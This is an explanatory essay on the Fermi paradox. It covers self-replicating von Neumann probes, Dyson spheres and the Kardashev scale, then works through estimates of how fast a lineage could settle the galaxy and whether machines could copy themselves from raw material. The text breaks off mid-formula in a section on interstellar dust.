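# Would an expanding civilisation turn whole galaxies into computing matter, and what does the absence of visible megastructures argue against?

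## The question, its terms and the argument in outline

The Milky Way is about 13 billion years old and holds roughly a hundred billion stars. If one civilisation in it had long ago built spacecraft able to copy themselves, the copies could by now have visited every star. Several writers on the far future expect such machines to surround stars with collectors, take planets apart and rebuild the material as computers, until little of the galaxy is left in its natural state. Astronomers have surveyed large numbers of stars and galaxies but have found no convincing case of anything like this.

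The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the question of why we see no sign of anyone else in a galaxy so large and so old. One branch of it concerns the absence of visible megastructures and what this implies about *expansionist lineages*, meaning civilisations and their descendants, biological or machine, that keep settling new star systems. Would such a lineage turn whole galaxies into computing matter? If so, is the natural look of the sky good evidence that no such lineage exists?

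### Three degrees of change

Discussions of the subject often conflate reaching, harvesting and converting a galaxy. Probes have *reached* a galaxy when they have arrived at its stars. A lineage has *harvested* the galaxy when its structures capture much of the starlight, and has *converted* it when its machines have rebuilt much of the matter.

The solar system can illustrate each. A car-sized probe on the Moon would mean that somebody had reached us, but the galaxy would look the same as it does now even if every star had such a probe. A swarm of solar panels that caught half of the Sun's light would count as harvesting, with a *covering fraction* (the share of starlight that artificial structures intercept) of 0.5. Breaking up Jupiter and making processors out of the debris would be conversion, but of only about a thousandth of the solar system's mass, because the Sun holds nearly all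 of it.

Harvesting can also happen without much conversion, and vice versa. Thin collectors could catch all of a star's light while leaving most of its planets alone. A civilisation could also rebuild a planet as an archive that runs on very little power, which would convert a lot of matter but harvest almost no energy.

### Where the idea came from

The earliest idea in the argument is the self-copying machine. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to build another machine as complicated as itself. He imagined a constructor in a store of spare parts, able to build whatever a coded description specifies. Given its own description, it builds a second constructor, but the second has no description to work from and so can't build a third. To solve this, von Neumann added a copier, which duplicates the description without interpreting it,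 and a controller, which puts the duplicate into the new machine. The description is therefore used twice, once as instructions to carry out and once as text to copy. Living cells turned out to use DNA in much the same way.

The theory was about logic, but later writers imagined putting the constructor on a spacecraft. *Cosmological thinking* (Bertolami, 2010) describes a *self-replicating probe*, or von Neumann probe, as a propulsion system plus a universal replicator. The probe flies to a neighbouring star, finds raw material there, builds several copies of itself and launches them towards the next stars. The physicist Frank Tipler saw in 1980 that this lowers the cost of sending probes. In a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, he pointed out that the builders need pay for only a few probes, enough for one to succeed in copying itself elsewhere. If the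 number of probes doubles with each generation, 37 doublings give more than a hundred billion, one for each star in the galaxy. The pace of expansion therefore depends mainly on distance and hardly at all on copying. The *expansion front*, the boundary between settled and unsettled space, can move no faster than the ships.

The physicist Freeman Dyson contributed the idea of harvesting a star. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022), he wanted a way to find civilisations with no interest in communicating, without relying on radio messages from them. In his one-page 1960 report, *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, he argued from growth. At 1 percent a year, population and industry expand by a factor of a trillion in about 3,000 years, a short time in the life of a star. The ultimate limits on a species in a system like ours would be the Sun's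 output, 4 × 10²⁶ watts, and the accessible matter, which Dyson took to be the mass of Jupiter. Taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Spread over a sphere at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun, the material would form a layer two or three metres thick, enough in his view for a habitat and the machinery to exploit the light.

Such a structure must give off as much energy as it takes in, as low-temperature radiation or *waste heat*, or it would keep getting hotter. Setting the two flows equal gives its temperature T through L = 4πr²σT⁴, where L is the star's luminosity, r the radius of the sphere and σ the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. For the Sun and Dyson's radius, T is about 280 kelvin, roughly the temperature of a cool day on Earth. An object at that temperature shines most strongly in the infrared, near 10 microns. Dyson therefore proposed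 searching for objects that are dark in visible light and bright at that wavelength.

In his paper, Dyson wrote "I do not argue that this is what will happen in our system", but a few paragraphs later he expected any intelligent species to surround its star within a few thousand years of industrialising. The argument from the absence of visible megastructures depends on something like this stronger claim. In a 2008 interview, Dyson called the sphere "a little joke".

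The astronomer Jason Wright recounts in *Dyson Spheres* (2020) that Dyson wrote later in 1960 that he had proposed a swarm of objects on independent orbits, and that a solid shell or ring would be mechanically impossible. The popular picture of a solid shell is therefore a misreading. Wright applies the term *Dyson sphere* to any collection of artificial material around a star that gives off significant waste heat, whatever its shape or purpose. A Dyson sphere is the standard example of a *megastructure*, an artificial structure of planetary size or larger.

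In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev carried the idea from stars to galaxies by sorting civilisations according to the power they use. Converted to watts, the figures that Centauri Dreams gives from the original are these:

| Kardashev type | Scale of power | Watts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | Close to humanity's consumption in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² |
| II | The output of a star | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| III | The output of a galaxy | 4 × 10³⁷ |

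Kardashev was interested in which civilisations would have enough power to broadcast a large amount of information by radio across the galaxy in all directions. His scale is a poor guide to how far a civilisation has travelled. If a civilisation sent one probe to each of a hundred billion stars, and each probe drew a kilowatt, together they would use 10¹⁴ watts. The civilisation would have reached the whole galaxy while using less than a trillionth of the power of a Type II civilisation.

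Dyson's habitat was meant as living space, Kardashev's power was meant for transmitters, and none of this work proposed turning galaxies into computers. That idea requires *computing matter*, or computronium, which is matter arranged to perform as much computation as physics or engineering allows. Norman Margolus and Tommaso Toffoli of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed it in 1991 as a programmable material that could model almost any real object.

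A year later the roboticist Hans Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, linked computation to expansion into space. In his scenario, robots spread into space because biological humans are badly suited to it. As their territory grows, the frontier becomes a smaller share of it, because a sphere's volume grows faster than its surface. The robots therefore compete increasingly by making finer use of the matter they already hold, until all activity in the inhabited region is computation. Competition drives both the expansion and the shift to computation, and nobody has to plan either.

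Moravec also estimated how much room there would be for simulated people. A person with a simulated body and surroundings might take 10¹⁸ bits to store, and a city of a million people 10²⁴. At a hundred atoms per bit, the solar system's 10⁵⁶ atoms could hold 10³⁰ such cities, and a galaxy of 10¹¹ similar systems could hold 10⁴¹. But Jupiter contains only about 10⁵⁴ atoms, so nearly all the material would have to come from the Sun. The estimate also covers only storage, not the energy needed to run the cities.

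In a 1995 prediction recorded by Elon University, Moravec described a sphere of cyberspace inside an advancing shell of robots. He said that from outside it would look like "a region of space glowing warmly". The glow would be the kind of waste heat Dyson described, produced by computers.

Robert Bradbury, a computer scientist and futurist, worked out between 1997 and 1999 what a computer around one star might look like. His *Matrioshka brain*, named after nested Russian dolls, is a set of Dyson spheres one inside another. The innermost shell runs hot on direct starlight. Its waste heat powers the next shell, which runs cooler, and so on outwards. Cooler shells can use less energy to erase each bit, because the minimum needed, the *Landauer limit*, is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In steady operation, the outermost shell still has to radiate about as much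 power as the star produces, but at longer wavelengths.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil makes the most sweeping version of the claim in *The Intelligent Universe* (2002). He expects intelligence to grow "in", by computing with finer and finer structures of matter, and "out", by using more matter when inward growth meets resistance. He predicts that our intelligence will saturate the solar system in the twenty-second century and then spread outward at the speed of light. If there are shortcuts through space, which he calls a conjecture, it could spread faster and fill the universe within 300 years. The 300-year figure is an extrapolation that assumes computing capacity will multiply a thousandfold every decade for thirty decades. It doesn't explain how anyone would move or rebuild that much matter. More than twenty years later, in *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil still expects intelligence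 to spread through the universe and turn ordinary matter into computronium, "matter organized at the ultimate density of computation".

### The argument

Put together, these ideas make an argument with five premises.

1. One lineage can reach every star in its galaxy in a time that is short compared with the galaxy's age.
2. Its machines keep copying themselves for as long as that takes.
3. The machines can harvest the starlight and convert the matter that they reach.
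4. At least one lineage wants to do this.
5. The result would be visible from Earth.

If all five premises hold, and such a lineage arose early enough in a galaxy that astronomers have examined, that galaxy should look engineered. None seems to. Wright reported that, as of 2020, searches had found no particularly good candidates for a galaxy-wide population of Dyson spheres. So no such lineage arose in time in the galaxies examined, or at least one premise is false.

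People who use the argument usually pick the first option. Kurzweil does, and so do those who think there must be a *Great Filter*, some step that makes it very unlikely that dead matter ever gives rise to a lasting, expanding civilisation. But the observation alone does not favour that option over a failure of one of the premises. To favour it, one needs independent reasons to believe all five premises, and those reasons vary greatly in quality. Travel and copying have had the most attention. Estimates of the time needed range from 150,000 years for ships near the speed of light to 2 billion years for probes as slow as Voyager. Even if all these estimates are right, they show only that probes could reach the stars. Whether the probes would then harvest and convert matter depends on premises 3 and 4, which concern engineering and motive.

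*The Search for Technosignatures* (Vidal, Fields and colleagues, 2026), a review of the possible observable traces of alien technology, stresses that a single expanding civilisation is enough for the argument, because its probes multiply without further help. They could continue even after their makers had died out. Many familiar explanations of the silence therefore look weak. Even if most civilisations destroy themselves, lose interest in space or prefer to stay at home, one exception would fill the galaxy. The writer and scientist David Brin called the underlying idea, that alien species will not all behave in the same way, the principle of non-exclusiveness.

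A single expanding lineage is enough for the argument, but the chance that one exists depends on how many civilisations there are and whether they all face the same obstacles. If N civilisations each have an independent chance p of starting to expand, the chance that none does is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1 percent and a thousand civilisations, that is about 1 in 23,000. With ten civilisations it is 90 percent, and the silence needs no special explanation. If probes always break down after a few generations, or if every advanced civilisation decides to stay small because of some discovery, the chances are not independent and a thousand civilisations are no more likely to expand than one.

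### Two observations, not one

The claim "We see no aliens" combines two observations that bear on different premises. The first is that there are no extraterrestrials on Earth now, which the astronomer Michael Hart called *Fact A* and made the basis of a well-known 1975 paper. The second is that no distant star or galaxy looks engineered.

Fact A is about our own neighbourhood and bears mainly on whether anyone has reached us. Hart and Tipler concluded from it that we are alone. Vidal and colleagues call that reasoning flawed, because nobody has searched systematically for probes or traces of past visits. They seem right about small or dormant objects. They note that even on Earth, artefacts of a civilisation more than about 4 million years old would be unlikely to turn up, so a visit in the age of the dinosaurs could easily have left nothing for us to find. We can say with confidence that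 nobody openly occupies the Earth, and that nobody has harvested or converted the solar system on any large scale, since the Sun shines unobstructed and Jupiter is still there. The second statement is much more secure than any claim that no probe has ever come.

The absence of distant megastructures is evidence about far more territory than the absence of nearby probes, and it is easier to test because astronomers can look for waste heat without guessing where aliens would leave a probe. But it is evidence only about large-scale energy harvesting. A galaxy with a quiet machine at every star would look natural, and one whose planets had become cold archives probably would too. We also see distant galaxies as they were when their light left them, so if an expansion began less than 100 million years ago in a galaxy 100 million light years away, we could not see it yet.

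## How long one lineage would need to reach every star

We need only three quantities to estimate how quickly one lineage could reach every star: the length of a typical hop between stars, the speed of the ships, and the time spent at each star before launching more ships.

### The speed of the front

If a hop has length d, the ships fly at speed v and each stop lasts a time T, the front advances by d every d/v + T years. This gives

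front speed = d / (d/v + T)

The Milky Way's disc is about 100,000 light-years across, so a front that moves in hops of 10 light-years crosses it in 10,000 hops. Here are the results for ships at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c), at 0.01c, and at the speed of Voyager 1, about 17 kilometres a second:

| Ship speed | Stop at each star | Time per hop | Time to cross the disc |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
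| 0.1c | 500 years | 600 years | 6 million years |
| 0.01c | 500 years | 1,500 years | 15 million years |
| 0.1c | 10,000 years | 10,100 years | 101 million years |
| Voyager 1 | 500 years | 177,000 years | 1.8 billion years |

The last row agrees well with Jason Wright's figure of 2 billion years, reported in Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026). In the third row the ships spend 99 percent of their time waiting, so faster engines would barely shorten the crossing. Even so, the crossing takes only about 1 percent of the galaxy's age, rounded to ten billion years. The average stop would have to last about a million years for the crossing to take the full ten billion.

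Nobody knows how long a real stop would be. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) sketches a design that would need about 1,000 years per generation, given manufacturing and space technology ten times better than existed then. With stops of that length, the crossing at 0.1c would take 11 million years. The formula treats the route as a straight line of equal hops, but real stars are unevenly spaced and often off to one side. Correcting for this might double or triple the times, which matters little for most of the table.

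Copying the probes adds very little to these times. Starting from one probe, their number would need to double only 38 times to match 250 billion stars, towards the high end of estimates for the Milky Way. At one doubling every 600 years, that would take about 23,000 years if there were always an unvisited star nearby. But the front needs 6 million years to cross the galaxy, so the probes behind it soon run out of new stars and only those at the edge can still reach any. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019) calculate in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* that the galaxy is old enough to hold 100 billion settlements descended from one, unless each settlement has to wait more than 270 million years between launches.

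### What Hart and Tipler calculated

Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, imagined crewed expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light-years, whose colonies would later send out their own. At 0.1c and with no pauses, the frontier would pass through most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, covering 65,000 light-years, which is not quite edge to edge. Pauses about as long as the voyages would roughly double the time, and Hart considered 2 million years ample.

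Hart also calculated how much fuel a ship would need. A ship of mass M at 0.1c has a kinetic energy of 0.005Mc², and fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc². Hart assumed that only a third of this energy would become kinetic energy. The ship and its fuel must then start with 3.14 times the mass of the ship alone. Because the ship also has to slow down on arrival, this factor applies twice, giving a total of 9.88M, or about nine tonnes of fuel for each tonne of ship. The calculation doesn't cover engine design, but it shows that a known energy source could supply enough energy for travel at 0.1c.

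Hart used the timescale to reject the idea that others exist but haven't had time to get here. He divided the galaxy's ten billion years into 5,000 units of 2 million years. If the idea were right, the first species able and willing to travel between the stars would have taken about 5,000 units to appear, and we would have followed within a single unit. Hart thought that too great a coincidence. The argument is weaker if something delayed all civilisations together. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has suggested that gamma-ray bursts could repeatedly reset the development of life across much of the galaxy. But evolution on separate planets would then have to produce civilisations within a few million years of each other, which seems unlikely.

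Tipler's figure is much longer than Hart's because Tipler assumed much slower ships. He wrote that a self-copying machine of roughly human intelligence, carried by the rockets of 1980, could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years. Crossing 100,000 light-years in that time requires an average speed of 100 kilometres a second, about six times Voyager's.

Later writers often misreport these numbers. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues credit both men with 650,000 years. Universe Today's *David Kipping Has a New Take on the Existence of Advanced Life* gives their range as 300,000 to 20 million years, which excludes Tipler's own figure. Wiley's *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives 4 million to 300 million years for Hart, Tipler and Jones together, although Hart's estimates are all below 4 million. The errors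 don't affect the premise, since every figure is a small fraction of the galaxy's age, but they can make a difference in assumed ship speed look like a disagreement about the galaxy.

### Settlers who wait for their population to grow

A settlement can't launch a new expedition until it has enough people to spare. The Los Alamos scientist Eric Jones simulated expansion under this constraint in *Estimates of Expansion Timescales*. In the simulation, each settlement's population grows by 0.1 percent a year, and one person in 10,000 emigrates each year, travelling at 0.1c to one of the two nearest open sites. Neighbouring sites are about 7 light-years apart. Jones estimates that filling the galaxy would most likely take 60 million years, and at most 300 million. An earlier note by Jones gave 10 to 20 million years.

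The results fit a formula with the same form as the one above, in which the stop lasts

T = (1/α) ln(2α/γ)

where α is the yearly growth rate and γ the yearly emigration rate. With Jones's values T is about 3,000 years, while the trip itself takes only about 70, so the front moves some sixty times more slowly than the ships. Emigration appears only inside the logarithm. Cutting it from one person in 10,000 to one in 100 million lengthens the stop from 3,000 to 12,000 years, which is roughly how Jones gets his maximum.

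In 1981 William Newman and Carl Sagan reached a very different answer of more than a billion years. They treated settlement as diffusion, the way one gas spreads through another, with a term added for population growth. The front moves at Δ√(αγ/2), where Δ is the distance between settlements. Because the emigration rate is under the square root, it affects the speed far more than in Jones's formula. At Jones's preferred rates, both formulas give about 60 million years. With growth still at 0.1 percent but emigration at one in 100 million, the rate Newman and Sagan favoured, diffusion gives about 6 billion years and Jones's formula about 240 million.

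Jones objects that diffusion is valid only if the population changes little from one site to the next. With an emigration rate that low, the equation produces a front about 0.4 percent as thick as the distance between neighbouring settlements, so the smooth curve describes a change in population where there are no settlements. He seems right, and his simulation of separate settlements is the better model.

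Jones's assumptions about emigration and growth rates are less secure. He calls an annual emigration rate of one in 100 million a gross underestimate, since Irish emigration reached 1 percent a year in the nineteenth century. But a passage to America cost far less than a starship would, and Jones himself suspects that emigration would nearly cease if sending each emigrant took more than a few years' work. Population growth matters even more. If it falls below about 0.01 percent a year, his timescales become comparable with the age of the solar system, and he puts the growth rate of human hunter-gatherers at only 0.0015 percent. Newman and Sagan argued that any long-lived civilisation must have low growth, and that a civilisation with low growth won't settle other systems. If population pressure drives settlement, this is a serious objection to the premise that a civilisation would keep expanding.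 But population pressure may not be the motive, since moving people between stars can hardly relieve crowding at home.

The energy needed for each voyage could also slow the front. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite Stephen Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 0.05c would need 6,900 zettajoules (a zettajoule is 10²¹ joules), about six years' output for an economy of 900 billion people. At Jones's growth rate, 10,000 settlers would take some 18,000 years to reach that population. If every settlement had to grow that large before launching a ship, the front would still cross the galaxy in a little under 200 million years. The energy requirement would prevent the galaxy from being settled only if it stopped people from going at all, which Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues consider possible.

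A self-copying probe avoids most of this delay because it doesn't have to raise a population before it can build the next probe. It stops only long enough for mining and construction. Wiley adds that if a civilisation consists of machines, exploring and settling become the same activity. The settlers travel on the probes, and some of them can begin building the next ships while others develop the new system.

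### Simulated probes

In 2007 Rasmus Bjørk simulated probes that can't copy themselves. Each host probe carried eight smaller ones, which explored a region of 40,000 stars at 0.1c, then returned to the host to travel to the next region. *Slingshot Dynamics for Self Replicating Probes and the Effect on Exploration Timescales* (Nicholson and Forgan, 2013) reports that eight hosts took 292 million years to explore about 4 percent of the galaxy, and 200 hosts took 15 million.

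A fixed fleet of modest size could in principle visit every star well within the galaxy's age, although writers sometimes take these results as evidence that exploring the galaxy is slow. At the same pace, eight hosts would need over 7 billion years to cover the whole galaxy, but 200 would need only about 400 million. The machines would have to keep working for hundreds of millions of years, which is a very demanding condition. If probes can copy themselves, each has to survive only one trip and one round of construction. Wiley criticises Bjørk for leaving out copying because of arguments about its dangers that Wiley considers unsound.

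A slow probe might speed up by swinging closely around a moving star, a slingshot that barely changes the star's own motion. *The Effect of Probe Dynamics on Galactic Exploration Timescales* (Forgan, Papadogiannakis and Kitching, 2012) simulates a single probe visiting a million stars, starting at 3 × 10⁻⁵c, similar to Voyager's speed. The probe needed 45 billion years to visit them all under its own power, but only 400 million years with a slingshot at every star. The boost becomes negligible above about 0.01c, because a faster probe passes the star too quickly for gravity to bend its path much.

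Nicholson and Forgan then let the probes copy themselves in a box of 200,000 stars. This cut the time from about 10 billion years to 5–10 million years for powered flight, and from about 100 million years to 1 million with slingshots. Extrapolating to the whole galaxy, they estimated 100 million years for powered probes and 10 million for those using slingshots.

The powered estimate can't be right for the real Milky Way, because a probe at 3 × 10⁻⁵c takes 3.3 billion years to travel 100,000 light-years, however many copies it makes on the way. Nicholson and Forgan scaled up by the number of stars from a compact box with about twelve times the density of stars near the Sun, but the galaxy is a wide, thin disc. The slingshot estimate of 10 million years is possible, since a probe at 0.01c could cross the galaxy in that time. But it is a minimum, and it generously assumes that the probes gather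 all their building material from the thin gas between the stars, that they never stop, and that each has instant access to every other probe's destination.

In the slingshot runs, visiting every star took almost three times as long as visiting 99 percent of them. Nicholson and Forgan attribute the delay to their rule that the first probe to claim a star keeps it, even when another probe is much closer. Better coordination should remove most of the delay. A more basic limitation is that a slingshot probe only flies past each star, so it can take photographs but cannot mine a planet or collect starlight. Harvesting or converting the galaxy would require probes to brake at each star and lose much of the speed they had gained.

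### Gaps behind the front

A settlement front can advance quickly on average and still miss some stars. In 1998 the physicist Geoffrey Landis modelled this with percolation theory, the mathematics of whether a liquid can flow through connected pores in a material. In his model, each new colony either sends out ships of its own, with probability P, or never does. He used P = 1/3 and argued that a typical system has about five neighbours within reach.

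If P is below a critical value, the expansion always ends with any remaining colonisers trapped inside a shell of colonies that have no interest in going further. Above the critical value, the expansion can go on for ever, but it leaves behind pockets enclosed by such colonies, and the Earth could be in one. For the cubic grid that Landis used as his example, the critical value is about 0.31, close to the 1/3 he chose for P. The true value of P is unknown, and a small change in it would determine whether the lineage stalls or fills the galaxy.

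The trapping also depends on colonies never dying and never changing their policy. Wiley reran the model with each assumption removed. When colonies die, they leave openings in the shell, and the colonisers inside get out. When colonies have even a small chance of changing their policy, the expansion eventually reaches every site. His time steps don't correspond to years, so the runs don't show how long this would take. But by the table's arithmetic, if the front waited an average of 100,000 years at each hop for a colony to change its policy, it would cross the galaxy in about a billion years.

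Landis and most other modellers also kept the stars still, but Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues let them move. In their model, only a fraction f of systems can be settled, and ships have a limited range. If the stars didn't move and were as dense as they are near the Sun, a range of 10 light-years would leave the settleable systems in isolated groups unless f were above roughly 0.4. Doubling the range lowers the threshold to about 0.05, because the volume within reach grows as the cube of the range.

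In a moving galaxy, a settlement with no target in range can wait for one to drift by. Near the Sun, stars move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres a second, and the fastest carry settlements along at about 100 kilometres a second. Even if the ships add almost nothing to this motion, the front crosses the galaxy in about 300 million years, whatever the values of f and the range. The group extrapolated this order-of-magnitude estimate from boxes a few hundred light-years wide, and real stars orbit the galactic centre instead of drifting freely across the galaxy. In their own summary, they give a looser figure of up to about a billion years for slow ships. In a later simulation, described on the blog Roughly Daily, ships travelled at 10 kilometres a second and left only once every 10,000 years, and settling the inner galaxy took a billion years. Star motion therefore seems to rule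 out a front that stalls permanently, but perhaps not one that takes a billion years.

Gaps reappear if settlements die. Suppose the average settlement lasts a time Tₛ and finds an opportunity to launch every Tₗ years. Once births and deaths balance, the settled share of the suitable systems is

X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ

If settlements last twice as long as the wait between launches, half the suitable systems are empty at any moment. If they last no longer than the wait, the average model predicts that the lineage dies out, but in the simulations a few clusters survived because their members kept resettling one another. In one run with such clusters, a system had an 89 percent chance of going a million years without being settled. With f at 0.03 and settlements that last a million years, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues put the chance that no one visited the Earth in the past million years at about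 10 percent. They conclude that Fact A is compatible with a settled galaxy.

Machines that need no habitable planet would close most of these gaps. They need starlight and some solid material, which most stars can probably supply, so f is close to 1 and a range of 10 light-years is enough to connect the galaxy without stellar motion. If a machine outpost could launch a probe every 1,000 years and lasted a million years, X would be 99.9 percent. Systems could still be left empty by a fault that stops the machines from copying, or by a decision to leave certain systems alone.

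The gaps are also temporary. Under the group's formula for independent encounters, a 10 percent chance of going unvisited for one million years implies a one in ten billion chance of going unvisited for ten million. Clustering would make long gaps more likely than that, but the solar system has existed for 4.5 billion years. A brief settlement long ago could have vanished from the geological record, so finite lifetimes may well explain why nobody is here now. They are a much weaker explanation for why nobody has ever rebuilt the solar system, because Jupiter would still be missing if a lineage had taken it apart two billion years ago and then died out.

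## Whether a machine can go on copying itself from star to star

Probes can cross the galaxy quickly only if each one, on reaching a star, can build others as good as itself. With hops of 10 light-years, a lineage has to do this about 10,000 times in a row to cross the disc. The process might fail because nobody can build such a machine, or because the copies get worse until the copying stops.

### What the machine has to make

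A newly arrived probe has to find a body with the right elements, mine it, and refine the ore into metals, glass, plastics and fuel. From these it makes parts, including motors, sensors and computers, then assembles them into a new probe, which it tests and launches. The new probe must do the same elsewhere, so it has to carry, or be able to build, every furnace, drill and printer the work requires. *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012) therefore describes a collection of different machines that can copy the whole collection, whereas many writers imagine a single device that divides like a bacterium.

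A system's *closure* is the share of its own parts that it can make. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a factory with full closure has to make all its own components and all the tools for making them. Its power plant must also supply more energy than it takes to mine, refine and build everything, including the next power plant, and the factory must be able to store and copy its own instructions.

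Even a small gap in closure (a probe's ability to make all its own parts) is a serious problem. A probe that can make everything except its computer chips has to carry chips for all its descendants, about 1,000 sets for just ten generations of doubling.

### Designs, from 443 tonnes to 30 grams

Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe one of the earliest engineering studies of a self-copying machine, a Moon factory designed during a NASA summer study in 1980. A 100-ton "seed" lands, and paving robots melt the soil into basalt slabs for a foundation. Mining robots dig a circular pit around the site and bring the soil to three sectors, which extract chemicals, make parts and assemble machines. The factory grows outwards and can eventually build copies of itself.

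*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives an example of why NASA was interested in self-replication. A 100-ton plant that couldn't copy itself would need 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells. If the plant could double every year, about 13 years would be enough. But to prove that the factory could make all its own parts (closure), the NASA team would have had to list every part, down to the last screw and washer, and show that the factory could make each one in the right quantity. The team argued that closure was plausible but didn't draw up the list.

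Freitas applied the idea to starships in the same year. His probe drops a 443-tonne seed (later writers round this up to 500) on a moon of a giant planet. The seed takes 500 years to grow into a factory, which then builds one probe every 500 years, so the first copy is ready after 1,000. Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022) lists thirteen kinds of robot in the scheme, including fabricators that make everything from threaded bolts to semiconductor chips. Freitas gave no parts list here either. He estimated which elements the seed would contain from average annual US consumption in the mid-1970s, leaving out such things as the carbon black in car tyres.

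Forty years later, Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, asked how much of itself a probe could copy with existing or near-term technology. Their craft has a mass of about 70 kilograms. It collects asteroid material with a robotic arm and prints mechanical parts from metal powder mixed with a binder. It can make 47 kilograms of this mass, and the rest, including the computers, sensors and solar cells, has to come from Earth. It also has to stay in the solar system because it runs on sunlight. They considered AI the most prominent constraint, but AI has advanced greatly since then, and the chips and solar cells now look like the harder problem.

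Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a probe could manage with partial copying, repair, scavenging and spare parts. That seems right for the stars near home. For the whole galaxy, sending 23 kilograms to each of 100 billion stars would take 2.3 billion tonnes, somewhat more than the world's yearly output of steel. A rich civilisation could perhaps supply that much, but the expansion would stop when the civilisation stopped sending parts, so the probes could not outlast their makers for long.

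The space engineer Alex Ellery hopes self-replicating probes can do without modern chips. In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Ellery reasons that robots are arrangements of electric motors and computers are arrangements of switches, so a machine that could print motors and switches from local material could build nearly everything else. Ellery proposes vacuum tubes for the switches, which need only a handful of materials such as tungsten, nickel and glass. Tubes are bulky, so they would form analogue neural networks, which need fewer of them than a conventional processor.

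At the other extreme, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, assume a replicator of only 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. Their upper limit is Freitas's 500 tonnes, about 17 million times heavier. Their main reason for thinking 30 grams possible is that a one-gram acorn can build an oak, which makes more acorns. But an acorn starts in soil, with water and air, and doesn't have to make a computer or a rocket. The comparison shows that a very small object can direct the growth of a very large one, but not that 30 grams is enough to start an industry on a bare asteroid.

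### What exists so far

Robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary reported that the Japanese firm Fujitsu Fanuc planned to open a plant in late 1980 where robots would build other robots, overseen by 100 supervisors. But a plant like that buys its metal and chips. According to Borgue and Hein, the only self-copying hardware in 2020 worked by assembling ready-made parts.

Ellery's group has worked on the earlier steps. It has 3D-printed an electric motor, although the coils were conventionally wound and some assembly was done by hand. Planetary Perspectives' *Cosmic Clue* reports that the group has also extracted aluminium from imitation lunar soil and printed it into working hardware. In 2022 it had yet to print a vacuum tube, the machine's basic switch, so "imminent" seems much too strong. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, Ellery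 (2025) returns to the case for such probes and asks what traces of them we should look for.

The newest developments are mostly plans. Ivliev lists a chip plant in Texas, announced in March 2026 and meant mainly to supply computers in orbit, and a SpaceX design for a data-centre satellite, unveiled that June. Longer-term plans include making solar panels and radiators on the Moon. Ivliev calls these commercial ambitions, "not validated engineering outcomes". If they succeed, lunar factories will supply much of the mass, but the chips will still come from Earth.

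No machine in this work has built a complete copy of itself from raw rock. Life is still the best evidence that such a machine is possible. A bacterium has full closure, and Wiley finds it absurd to suppose that a civilisation thousands of years ahead of us couldn't imitate what cells do. It is hard to see what law of physics would prevent it. How long it would take is much less clear, but even a 10,000-year delay would not affect the argument about the galaxy.

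### Stopping at the next star

A replicator has to brake before it can mine anything, and it has to bring the means of braking with it. The relativistic rocket equation relates the change in speed Δv to the mass before braking, m₀, and the mass left afterwards, m₁:

Δv = c tanh(w ln(m₀/m₁))

Here c is the speed of light and w is the effective exhaust speed as a fraction of c. Solving for the starting mass gives

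m₀ = m₁ exp(artanh(Δv/c) / w)

The exponential makes a slow exhaust extremely costly. Armstrong and Sandberg take w to be 0.567 for antimatter, 0.0843 for fusion and 0.0397 for fission. To bring their 30-gram replicator to a stop, the probe must have these masses at launch:

| Speed | Antimatter | Fusion | Fission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of c | 0.079 kg | 20 kg | 31,100 kg |
| 80% of c | 0.21 kg | 13,600 kg | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ kg |
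| 99% of c | 3.2 kg | 1.3 × 10¹² kg | 2.9 × 10²⁷ kg |

The last entry means that stopping something that weighs as much as a few coins would require about one and a half times the mass of Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use fission only at 50 percent of light speed, fusion at 80 percent and antimatter at 99 percent.

Such speeds matter for travel between galaxies, but a lineage of replicators can fill a single galaxy at 0.1c or less. At 0.1c, the same equation gives a starting mass of 3.3 times the payload for fusion and 12.5 times for fission. Even a 500-tonne replicator would need a starting mass of only 1,600 tonnes with fusion or 6,300 tonnes with fission.

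These figures assume nearly perfect engines, with almost all the reaction's energy going into the exhaust and the rocket gradually feeding its own structure into the engine. Freitas's design, which follows an existing study of a fusion starship, is far heavier. It needs 107,000 tonnes to stop a 1,000-tonne payload from 0.12c. Adding the fuel for speeding up brings the total at departure to 10.7 million tonnes, more than 10,000 times the payload, compared with Hart's figure of about ten times for 0.1c. Armstrong and Sandberg attribute most of Freitas's 500 years per copy to the time needed to collect fuel.

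A fixed launcher, such as a long magnetic gun, would remove the need to carry fuel for departure, and Armstrong and Sandberg rely on one. But each new outpost then has to build a launcher as well, which adds to the list of parts it must make.

Dust is the other danger on the way. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can survive the energy of a grenade, about 800 kilojoules. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain of 1.5 billionths of a gram carries that much. The number of probes to launch for each one that arrives is

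R = exp(dAρ)

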